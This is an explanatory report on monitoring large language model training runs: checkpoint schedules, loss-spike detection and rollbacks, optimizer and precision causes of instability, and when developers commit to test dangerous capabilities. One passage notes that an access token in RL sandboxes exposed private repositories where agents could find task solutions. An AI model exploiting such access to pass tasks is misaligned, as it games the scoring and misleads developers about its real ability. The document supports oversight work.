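# Monitoring frontier AI training runs at checkpoints: current practice and what developmental signals could add

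## Training runs, checkpoints and what can be measured on them

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training run starts with random weights and adjusts them over hundreds of thousands of steps. In each step, the network predicts a batch of text piece by piece, and the training software measures the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Large runs take weeks or months, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Monitoring a run means reading the measurements that training produces, testing some of the checkpoints, and using both to decide whether to continue.

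Most of this practice developed for engineering reasons, since a run that goes wrong unnoticed wastes a lot of money. Safety is another reason, because a model can acquire a hazardous skill, such as carrying out cyber attacks, well before training ends, and in some stages of training the unfinished model already operates real software.

Few developers document a large run in full, but one recent project comes close. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six models with their logs, data and code, and described them in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The flagship model is the largest, with about 375 billion weights, of which it uses about 23 billion for each token (a word or a fragment of a word).

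### The stages of a run

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computation. The model reads web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training pushes down the loss, which is the average error of those predictions:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the batch, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Near the end of the flagship's first pre-training phase, the loss averaged 0.88, which (with natural logarithms) corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 per cent. The team then changed the mixture of training text and trained the model on another 8 trillion tokens. At the end of that second phase, the loss was 0.98. The higher loss does not mean that the model had got worse, because loss levels are only comparable on the same data. Anyone who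 sets an alarm on the loss has to reset it whenever the data change.

Mid-training keeps the pre-training objective but changes the data. The team trained the flagship on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with more reasoning, more long documents and records of software agents at work, and extended its context window from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Mid-training is short compared with pre-training, but it can greatly affect what a model can do. The team's previous flagship, which *K2-V2* (2025) describes, solved no problems from a 2025 mathematics competition before mid-training. During mid-training, which used less than a quarter as many tokens as pre-training, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose above 80 per cent.

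Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to predict text, but the text consists of demonstrations of the behaviour the developer wants, such as answering a question or completing a coding task.

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the objective itself. The model attempts a task, often by calling tools or running commands in a sandboxed computer, and a program or another model scores the result. In the K2-Horizon version the model makes a group of attempts at each task, between 8 and 128 depending on the domain, and each attempt i with score rᵢ receives an "advantage":

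Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt in a group scores the same, the training software discards the group because it gives no information about which attempts to prefer. What the model learns therefore depends on what the scorer rewards and what the environment lets the model access. The K2 Team found that an access token it had given its sandboxes for the code-hosting site GitHub also, through an oversight, opened the team's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to their tasks.

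The order of the later stages varies. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, lists supervised fine-tuning first, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then RL. For its flagship model, the K2-Horizon team instead trained five RL experts in parallel from the same checkpoint, merged their weights into one model, and only then fine-tuned it on demonstrations.

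| Stage | What the updates optimise | Extent in the K2-Horizon flagship |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Prediction of general text | 450,000 steps, 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Prediction of curated and longer text | 57,000 steps, 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores of the model's own attempts | Five experts in parallel, 4.7 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prediction of demonstrations | 330 billion tokens, 8.6 days |

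The order of the training stages affects when tests should be run. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, the flagship passed 37.8 per cent of attempts after mid-training, 46.1 per cent after RL and merging, and 70.2 per cent after fine-tuning. A developer whose last test of this model came at the end of RL would have missed most of the gain.

### What a checkpoint contains and why developers save it

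A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, usually with the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that uses the error on each batch to update the weights. AdamW, a common optimizer that the K2 Team used, keeps two running averages for every weight: the average of the changes computed from recent batches and the average of their squares. A developer needs these averages as well as the weights to continue a run exactly as it was, but needs only the weights to test the model. At the start of the second pre-training phase, the team kept the weights but discarded the optimizer state, and gradually raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) again over 1,000 steps.

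The flagship's final weights alone take up 758 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. A full checkpoint with weights and both averages at 32 bits, which is common during training, would take up roughly 4.5 terabytes. Because the files are so large, the team kept only some of the checkpoints it saved. It wrote one about every 250 steps, deleted older ones over time, and retained a milestone usually every 5,000 steps for evaluation. Each step covers 33.55 million tokens, so the frequent checkpoints are about 8.4 billion tokens apart and the milestones about 168 billion. Over the 450,000 steps of pre-training, this schedule produces about 1,800 checkpoints, of which about 90 are milestones.

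The frequent copies exist mainly for recovery. Hardware faults are routine on a large cluster, and after one, the job restarts from the last valid checkpoint. The copies also let engineers roll back to an earlier checkpoint and discard the steps since, as the K2 Team did 40 times during the flagship's pre-training. Checkpoints can also provide the starting point for a later stage of training, as when the team began mid-training from the average of four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart at the end of pre-training.

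The spacing of checkpoints limits what anyone can learn from them afterwards. If a skill is absent at one milestone and present at the next, comparing the two checkpoints cannot show whether it arrived over a few hundred steps or built up over all 5,000. Evenly spaced checkpoints are also poorly suited to the beginning of a run, when a network changes fastest. Pythia, an older suite of small models released for research on training, has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses all of these. The study's earliest checkpoint for OLMo 2, a later open model, is from step 1,000. On the usual schedule, the first K2-Horizon milestone comes after 168 billion tokens.

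### What developers can measure, and what it tells them

Someone monitoring a training run may want to know whether the run is healthy, what the model can do so far, or whether the model has acquired a new structure or way of working. Developers have three kinds of measurement, each best suited to one of these questions.

Training metrics mostly show whether a run is healthy. The training software computes them at every step, with almost no extra computation. *K2-V2* lists three that the team tracked: loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the loss that may pass or may ruin the run; the gradient norm, which is the overall size of the weight change computed from a batch before the optimizer rescales it; and the parameter norm, which is the overall size of the weights themselves. In an RL run, the natural metrics are the average score, the length of attempts and the rate of malformed tool calls.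 These need careful interpretation. For example, the K2-Horizon expert for office-type work raised the score it was optimising from 58.9 to 80.2 per cent, but that score included penalties for bad tool calls. Without the penalties, the score rose from 69.3 to 80.3 per cent, so about half of the apparent progress came from learning to avoid penalties.

Finding out what a model can do requires testing a checkpoint on tasks, because the loss curve can look healthy while performance drops. In the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, 20,000 steps into mid-training, scores fell by about 28 points on a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) and about 15 points on school mathematics (GSM8K), with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. The flagship model had similar brief drops on two other benchmarks late in mid-training.

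Such a drop may mean that the model temporarily lost an ability, or that it started writing its answers in a form the scoring program could not read. *K2-V2* gives some support for the second explanation. GSM8K scores were unstable during that model's mid-training, which the team attributed partly to changes in output format that caused parsing errors. The team also saw certain scores jump at the very start of a stage and then stay flat, which it interpreted as a change of style rather than new knowledge. A single test score at a single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that a model has gained or lost an ability.

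Whether a model has changed in kind is the hardest question, partly because there is no agreed test for it. Behaviour offers some evidence. After mid-training, the K2-Horizon flagship got stuck in 12.9 per cent of its Terminal-Bench attempts, sending interrupt or exit commands for five or more turns in a row. After RL and merging, it got stuck about as often, in 11.6 per cent of attempts, but in a different way. The share of consecutive turns inside these loops that repeated the previous commands word for word had fallen from 61.8 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Fine-tuning then reduced the loops to below 1 per cent, and the model learned to wait when the terminal stalled. The team found this by examining how the agent behaved, which takes more work than counting passes.

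Developers can also compare the internals of successive checkpoints without giving the model a task. The K2 Team did a version of this before merging its RL experts. A matrix of weights can be broken down into a set of directions and a strength for each. Putting the original model's strengths back into the experts undid a median of only 1.4 per cent of what RL had changed, and RL had turned the directions by a median of between 1.6 and 3.8 degrees, depending on the expert. RL had changed the weights very little by these measures, yet the corresponding expert's score on a test of tool use in banking rose from 11.0 to 24.0. The size of a change in the weights is evidently a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes.

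Research on how networks develop looks for better quantities to measure, such as the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a trained model's effective complexity. Researchers hope to find a developmental signal, meaning a measurement on checkpoints that shifts when the model enters a new developmental stage (a stretch of training in which it acquires a particular structure or skill). Such a signal might be useful to a safety team because tests cover only the abilities their designers thought of. A sign that the model had reorganised would give the team a reason to test again, or more widely, even if they did not know what to look for.

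### Open logs and closed runs

Nearly all public knowledge of how a run behaves from step to step comes from open projects. The K2-Horizon team published 380 checkpoints across its six models and the logs of 58 training runs. The flagship accounts for 68 of the checkpoints, spread over all its stages, so even this project released fewer milestone checkpoints than the schedule implies. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release that also lets outsiders inspect post-training checkpoint by checkpoint. Outside researchers use such checkpoints to study training. For example, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) traces the order in which skills appear, using about 20 public checkpoints per model from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families.

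Developers can release a model's weights while disclosing little about its training run. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. Releases that came with training code and data met 16.07 criteria on average. Those that offered little beyond the weights met 5.19, and the best of them scored below the worst of the fully open group. Part of that gap follows from how the groups were defined. But across the whole sample, only two releases gave a complete enough account of the computation used in the final run. Disclosure is not improving steadily either. Between successive releases in the same family, scores fell in 11 cases and rose in six.

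That audit leaves out models whose weights are secret, which include most of the strongest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers the companies that make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The 13 companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from the year before, according to Stanford (2025). Google, OpenAI, xAI and three others scored zero for basic information about the model, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports. The index covers much more than training, so it is only indirect evidence about monitoring, but a company that won't share basic information about its model is unlikely to publish its loss curves.

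The leading closed developers publish safety frameworks and selected test results. The frameworks set out which capabilities the developers test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. In the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" as appropriate, and to be open about how they do it unless that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that before a large run starts, companies should tell the public or their governments how they will watch for surprises during the run. He thinks the burden would be small because the companies must already have such plans. He accepts that some details could expose security weaknesses and should go only to governments.

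For now, the evidence on how large training runs work and the evidence on dangerous capabilities come from different sources. K2-Horizon provides the first kind. Closed developers probably save and restore checkpoints in much the same way, since their hardware fails too, but K2-Horizon's numbers may not apply to their runs. The project is also a limited guide to safety testing during a run, because the K2 Team puts its safety checks at the end of development, after training.

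## Detecting loss spikes and rolling a run back

Of the 40 rollbacks in the pre-training of the K2-Horizon flagship, 35 followed a loss spike. Most spikes pass within a few steps, but others leave the model damaged, and the two kinds can look alike at the first bad step.

Monitoring software detects an unusual rise in the loss and then checks how long it lasts. A narrow spike often corrects itself, while a wide one may mean the run is diverging. The team can then ignore the spike, skip the batches that set it off, roll the run back to an earlier checkpoint, or change the training recipe to make spikes rarer. *K2-V2* recommends automatic rollbacks only for wide spikes, because every restart uses extra computation and its developers had seen wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's later test results.

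### Scoring a spike

The K2 Team judges how unusual a loss value is by comparing it with recent history. It gives each step t a score:

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) / (1.4826 × MADₜ)

Here yₜ is the loss at step t, and mₜ is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1 per cent of the run. MADₜ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between the losses in that window and the rolling median. The factor 1.4826 puts the score in units of standard deviations when the noise follows a bell curve. A few extreme values barely move the medians, so one spike doesn't mask the next.

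*K2-Horizon* defines a spike episode as lasting from the first step at which z exceeds 5 until z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. The lower threshold for the end keeps one fluctuating spike from counting as several.

In this form, the score can be computed only after a run ends, because it compares each spike with the median and noise of the history that led to the final model. The team scored all spikes this way, including those on branches it later abandoned. For live monitoring, the team used a cruder rule based on fixed loss values.

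### Two spikes and the K2-Horizon loss monitor

Every 30 minutes, the K2-Horizon loss monitor reads the last 35 minutes of the training log. If it finds ten consecutive steps in which every loss exceeds 0.97 and at least one exceeds 1.2, it relaunches the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first flagged step. Checkpoints are 250 steps apart. If it finds five consecutive steps above 0.95, with at least one above 0.99, a looser test only sends a notification.

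Requiring ten high losses in a row filters out isolated noisy batches, and also requiring one much higher value filters out a loss that has settled a little above its usual level. The K2-V2 monitor used the same two conditions but applied them at every training step.

Two spikes from the flagship's first pre-training phase show how the rule works. In one, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. The jump was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, so it qualifies as an episode by z-score. The monitor would still take no action under its rules, because only one step was high, not ten, and 1.07 is below 1.2. It would not send a notification either, since that requires five high steps.

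The other spike began at step 84,114. The loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps, which easily meets both conditions for a restart. The monitor's rule would send the run back to step 84,000, the last multiple of 250 before the spike. The run actually continued to step 84,547, with its loss still above normal, and then restarted from step 82,001. It therefore also repeated about 2,100 steps of apparently healthy training from before the spike. The second attempt passed through the same steps without trouble.

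Fixed thresholds are easy to understand, but they only fit one range of losses. In the flagship's second phase, the loss was around 1, so an ordinary step would already exceed the floor of 0.97, and only the 1.2 condition would separate a spike from normal training.

A loss monitor also misses failures that don't raise the loss. Late in the K2-V2 run, the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the parameter norm almost stopped changing. The team suspected that the updates had become too small for the numerical format to register, so they held the learning rate at that value instead of letting it fall to zero. Rolling back without changing the schedule would have led to the same problem.

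### How often runs spike and what rollbacks cost

The K2 Team applied its z-score to every K2-Horizon pre-training run. In the table, "kept" episodes occurred in the training history that led to the final model, and "discarded" ones occurred on branches the team abandoned. *K2-Horizon* calls a return to an earlier checkpoint a rollback if it rewinds the run by more than 250 steps, and a restart otherwise.

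| Run | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Share discarded | Share of all episodes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
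| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| Flagship, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| Flagship, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

The flagship was the least stable model. It needed 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in phase 1 and 4.6 in phase 2, compared with 3.9 for the 7B model and at most 1.2 for the others. Size can't be the only reason, since the 7B model needed more rollbacks than the 32B model.

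Data can't be the only reason either. The 3.7B and 36B models saw the same batches in the same order, with the same peak learning rate, yet the smaller model had 225 episodes on its final history and the larger had 30. Unlike the 3.7B model, the 36B is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, Ant Group, 2025) describes such models as markedly less stable than conventional ones. The K2-Horizon flagship fits that description, but the 36B had the fewest episodes of any run in the table.

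In phase 1 of the flagship run, 69 per cent of the episodes never entered the final model's history. This probably overstates how many separate problems the rollbacks removed, because a spike that recurs when the run repeats the same steps is counted each time. Many phase-1 episodes stayed in the final history, and half of these lasted four steps or fewer, too short to meet the monitor's ten-step condition. They could still be tall, with the median episode peaking at about 17 times the usual fluctuation and the largest at about 950 times.

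Loss spikes do not always become rare as training goes on. The vast majority of K2-V2's spikes came in the first 40 per cent of the run, but in the K2-Horizon runs that held their learning rate constant, the share was only 43 to 67 per cent, where an even spread would give 40 per cent. The 0.9B model's learning rate fell steadily, as K2-V2's had, and its spikes were also concentrated early. The team suspects that a high constant learning rate makes spikes continue, although the 0.9B model also differed in size, batch size and data. Mid-training, which used a lower learning rate, was much calmer. Over 57,000 steps, the flagship needed three rollbacks, the deepest of 1,249 steps, and 12 spike episodes remained in its final history.

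The flagship's deepest rollback, 4,217 steps, discarded about 141 billion tokens, or 0.9 per cent of its pre-training. The 7B model's deepest rollback discarded 2 per cent. The published counts and maximum depths only allow bounds on the flagship's total discarded steps. Its 40 rollbacks discarded at least 17,000 steps, or about 4 per cent of the run's length. If every rollback had been as deep as the deepest in its phase, the total would have been about 164,000 steps, or 36 per cent. The true figure is probably much closer to the lower bound, but restarts from the latest checkpoint add to it.

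A reliable early warning would reduce these losses, and the gradient norm is an obvious candidate because training software already records it. The K2 Team modelled the chance that a spike begins at each step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how many spikes it had just had. In the ten steps before a spike, the gradient norm was informative: when its logarithm was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a spike would begin were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Between 11 and 100 steps before, the gradient norm did not measurably help predict spikes. The team notes that ten steps is so close to the start of a spike that the rise may be part of the spike itself.

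### When the same spike comes back

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the flagship's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.4, so the model was doing far worse than random guessing. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Of ten resumed attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps.

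A deeper rollback, to step 196,000, got the run past the bad point without a spike, and four later resumes from step 199,500 also passed it cleanly. But spikes then appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, and it got past the stretch near step 200,520 only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The monitor can resume from the same checkpoint any number of times. The team chose this deliberately, so that repeated failures would point an engineer to the bad checkpoint. The choice is debatable, since a counter could alert the engineer after the third failure instead of letting the cluster repeat the same steps dozens of times. The episode also shows that the nearest checkpoint may not be a safe place to resume, because its loss can be normal when it is saved even if the run is a few dozen steps from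 failure.

Loss spikes had also occurred in earlier training runs, including those of Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT, two large models from 2022. Teams of that period recovered by returning to earlier checkpoints, skipping the data near the spike or adjusting the learning rate. The PaLM team also restarted training from different checkpoints on the batches that had surrounded a spike, and the spike did not recur. This suggested that spikes resulted from the combination of particular batches and a particular model state, rather than from bad data alone.

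More recent experiments support that reading. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) provoked spikes in small models by raising the learning rate. They skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the loss over the last 1,000 steps, and restored the optimizer's state from one or two steps earlier. The spikes returned a little later. Ignoring the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest losses removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

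In one of their examples, a single word set off an extreme error. At the peak of a loss spike, a 162-million-parameter model had to predict the rest of "Commandery" after "Command". It put nearly all its probability on a wrong ending, with a loss of 610 on that one token. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss on the same target fell to 12.7. Removing the offending text would not have repaired the model, because many other contexts could have set off a similar error.

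### What makes a run unstable

Research on what causes loss spikes has focused on the optimizer and the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into predictions.

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, uses the same two running averages: m for the gradient g (the slope of the loss with respect to a weight) and v for its square. It updates each weight θ as follows:

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

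θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. β₂ sets how slowly v changes, and a common default is 0.999.

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces spikes to the delay in v. While training goes well, gradients shrink and v shrinks with them. Adam divides each update by √v, so the effective steps get longer until they are too long for the curvature of the loss and overshoot. The gradients then start to grow. A rise in v would shorten the steps again, but with β₂ at 0.999 each new squared gradient gets only a thousandth of the weight in the average, so v keeps falling while the gradients rise, and the loss spikes. Eventually the gradients become large enough to dominate the average, v rises, and the loss comes back down.

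This happens even on a problem as simple as minimising ½θ² for a single number θ. In theory, training becomes unstable when η/√v exceeds 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ controls the average m as β₂ controls v. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, this limit is 38, and spikes began at about that value whatever the learning rate. In one run with β₂ at 0.99, the steps became unstable at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845. When the averages covered far fewer steps, the loss oscillated but didn't spike.

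Lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent in a 187-million-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens, but a lower β₂ does not prevent them all. All the K2-Horizon models trained with β₂ at 0.95, which gives each new squared gradient fifty times as much weight as the default of 0.999, and the flagship still had 154 spike episodes in its final history.

The theory also suggests that the curvature of the loss along the current gradient, after Adam's rescaling, could warn of a spike. A spike should follow when this curvature stays above 2/η. In a model of about 10 million parameters, a version that required three consecutive steps above the limit matched all seven spikes. But it needs the value from the following step, so it leaves very little time to act. Bai and colleagues say the calculation is still demanding for models well beyond 200 million parameters.

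The final layer can fail much more slowly. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With plain gradient descent, the updates to this layer cancel out across the vocabulary, so the average logit doesn't tend to drift. Adam rescales the updates for common and rare tokens by different amounts, so they no longer cancel, and the average logit can drift far from zero.

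The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but large models usually do most of their computation in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. The gap is about 0.008 near 1 and 0.5 near 100. A difference of 0.5 between two logits makes one token about 65 per cent more probable than the other, so as the logits grow, rounding starts to erase differences that the predictions depend on.

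Chen and colleagues connect this to a failure they call a time-bomb spike, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates without recovering. They trained two 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens with different learning rates. The two models had nearly the same loss for most of training, and then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate began to rise steadily.

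To test whether rounding was responsible, they varied the precision of the final layer in 28-million-parameter models. Those that both stored and computed the layer in bfloat16 failed first. Models that stored it at 32 bits but computed in bfloat16, the standard arrangement for large runs, failed later. Models that did everything at 32 bits stayed stable in all five repetitions, even though their logits grew too. This is good evidence that rounding, rather than the size of the logits itself, caused the failures in these models.

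It is less clear how often this happens in large runs. The precision experiment used a peak learning rate of 0.1, about 700 times the K2-Horizon flagship's. But time bombs develop over long training, which is now normal. The 28-million-parameter models were trained on about 570 tokens per parameter, while the K2-Horizon 7B was trained on more than 3,000.

At each logging step, the training software can measure the rounding error by recomputing a batch's logits at 32 bits from the same internal state and comparing them with the ones the model used. In the small models, this error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. A rollback of a few hundred steps would probably not help at that point, because the drift has built up over most of the run.

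### Preventing spikes

Several fixes limit the growth of the logits. The PaLM team introduced z-loss (no relation to the z-score), which adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = prediction loss + λ(log Z)², where Z is the sum of e^(logit) over the vocabulary

If every logit rises by 5, log Z also rises by 5, but the probabilities stay the same. The penalty therefore limits the shared drift that doesn't affect the prediction loss. λ is small, typically 0.0001. Centring the final layer's weights after every step has a similar effect, as does training that layer with a simpler optimizer without Adam's rescaling. All three methods prevented time bombs in the experiments of Chen and colleagues and kept the rounding error low. Computing the layer at 32 bits also works, but it is slow and doubles the memory for the logits, which are often the largest block of intermediate results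 in training.

The Ling Team adopted a related fix. In its preliminary experiments, the size of the final layer's output often became unstable, particularly during spikes. The team then normalised that layer's weights before each prediction so that growth in the weights could not destabilise the output. *Every FLOP Counts* reports that this made training significantly more stable.

Attention layers need separate protection. They weight earlier tokens by multiplying a "query" vector for the current token with a "key" vector for each earlier one, and these products can also grow out of control. QK normalisation rescales queries and keys to a standard size before they are multiplied. Chen and colleagues used it in all their runs to rule out this source of spikes, so their results show that it doesn't prevent failures in the final layer, but they don't test how well it protects attention.

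The K2 Team changed a normalisation step inside the network. The usual method divides a vector of d numbers by its root mean square, which lets a single number grow as large as √d. The team instead normalised smaller groups of numbers separately, which lowers that limit. In the 7B model, using four groups lowered it from 64 to 32. *K2-Horizon* credits this method with substantially better stability. The flagship, which trained without it, was the least stable model, but the 7B still needed 43 rollbacks with it.

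Gradient clipping limits the damage from any one batch by shrinking a gradient whose norm exceeds a set value. The K2-Horizon flagship used a fixed limit of 1.0, which took effect on about 1.5 per cent of steps in phase 1 and 0.5 per cent in phase 2, but many spikes still occurred. An adaptive method compares each gradient with recent ones, so the limit changes during the run. The Ling Team combined the two ideas. Groups of processors trained separately for a while and then pooled their changes to the model's parameters. The software left out any group whose change was abnormal compared with its own recent changes, weighted the remaining groups' changes based on their size, and applied a fixed limit to large ones.

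### What a spike reveals about capability and behaviour

The height of a loss spike is a poor measure of how much capability the model has lost, because a few tokens can account for most of the rise. If one token in 500 has a loss of 100, the average loss goes up by 0.2 even when the model predicts all the others normally. That would be enough to lift the K2-Horizon flagship's loss far above its usual range.

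The K2-V2 team found that some wide loss spikes did lasting harm. The way to check for such harm is to test the model after the loss recovers. A smooth loss curve doesn't prove that the model is healthy, since benchmark scores dropped briefly during K2-Horizon's mid-training without a loss spike.

Spikes might also accompany useful changes. Bai and colleagues sort the spikes in their transformer experiments into neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic types, and suggest that some may mark a move from one region of the loss landscape to another. However, they have no precise way to tell the types apart. Spikes are also hard to use as a developmental signal because the optimizer and the number format can cause them without the model having learned anything new. The K2-Horizon logs can't show whether spikes coincide with changes in dangerous capabilities, because the team ran its safety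 checks after training.

A rollback can discard checkpoints that have already been tested. Those test results then describe a model that is not an ancestor of the final one, and the replacement branch may develop differently. The 7B model's deepest rollback, 22,124 steps, was long enough to discard at least four milestone checkpoints. A team that tests during training should record which branch each checkpoint belongs to and repeat the tests on the new branch after a rollback.

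## When developers have committed to test during training

Monitoring the loss takes almost no work. Dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, take much more, so developers have to choose when to run them.

In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a numerical rule in their safety frameworks for when to test models during training, and all three have since dropped it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's firmest commitments now concern releasing models, using them internally and publishing reports. The laws and codes that cover these companies let them decide when to test during training. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a new kind of threshold that would depend partly on how well a model predicts text.

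### Rules that counted computation

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase and every three months. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

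A developer calculates growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth in raw computation by the gain in efficiency. A footnote in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. The efficiency gain is harder to establish than the growth in computation. A developer can estimate it by training small models with the old and new methods and comparing how much computation each method needs to reach the same loss, but the gain may differ at full scale.

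The calendar intervals covered improvements that use little computation, such as better prompts, new tools and further fine-tuning. These can make an existing model more capable, but a rule based only on effective compute may miss them.

A test interval also needs a safety margin. Under a fourfold rule, a model can pass a test and then increase almost fourfold in effective compute before the next one. Anthropic's original policy therefore included a sixfold buffer, so the tests should give a warning while the model had at most a sixth of the effective compute of the dangerous level.

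In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer (version history in Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future. Without such predictions, a compute interval offers little protection against a capability that arrives suddenly.

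The calendar rule caused a different problem by putting tests under time pressure. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and said the extra time had allowed better elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. Some of its other tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This doubled the time an improvement could go unnoticed, but it was a reasonable trade if it produced better tests, since tests with poor elicitation can miss a capability no matter how often they are run.

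### The rules applied to one run

Suppose the last model a developer tested used 10²⁶ operations, and the next run will use 8 × 10²⁶. Each rule counts from the last tested model, so the fraction of the run at which the nth test falls due is:

fₙ = kⁿC₀ / (aC₁)

C₀ is the effective compute of the last tested model, and C₁ is the raw compute planned for the new run. The rule's factor, k, is 2, 4 or 6 here, and a is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the last model. A test is due only if fₙ is at most 1, because the run ends at 1.

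| Rule | Tests due with no algorithmic gain | Tests due with a threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every twofold increase | 25%, 50% and 100% of the run | 8%, 17%, 33% and 67% |
| Every fourfold increase | 50% | 17% and 67% |
| Every sixfold increase | 75% | 25% |

With the threefold gain, each step of training adds three times as much effective compute, so each test comes after a third as many steps as before. The new run totals 24 × 10²⁶ in effective compute, which is enough for one more test under the twofold and fourfold rules. The sixfold rule still produces only one test, which now comes much earlier and leaves the last three quarters of the run without another.

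A developer that underestimates the gain will test too late. If it assumes a twofold gain but the true gain is threefold, the fourfold rule will lead it to schedule the first test 25 per cent of the way through the run. By then, effective compute will have grown sixfold, the most that Anthropic's buffer allowed for.

The intervals also fit the later stages of training poorly. The K2-Horizon flagship's Terminal-Bench score nearly doubled during RL and fine-tuning, which together took about 13 days. Fine-tuning used only about 2 per cent as many tokens as pre-training and mid-training. A twofold compute rule would probably not have required a test during those two stages, and a three-month rule might not have either. Adding a test at the end of each stage would catch such a gain.

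### What replaced the numerical rules

| Developer | Early rule | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test at every doubling of effective compute | Tests before deployment, with optional assessment during development |
| Anthropic | Test at every fourfold increase and every three months, later six | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models |
| Google DeepMind | Aim to test at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Intention to test its most powerful models regularly |

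OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. That version has two main capability levels. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Critical rule can only work if OpenAI tests a model before development ends, but the company no longer commits to testing at a set compute interval. It has since announced a revision of the framework.

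In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development". It is firmer about releases, stating that the models it covers "undergo" a suite of evaluations before deployment.

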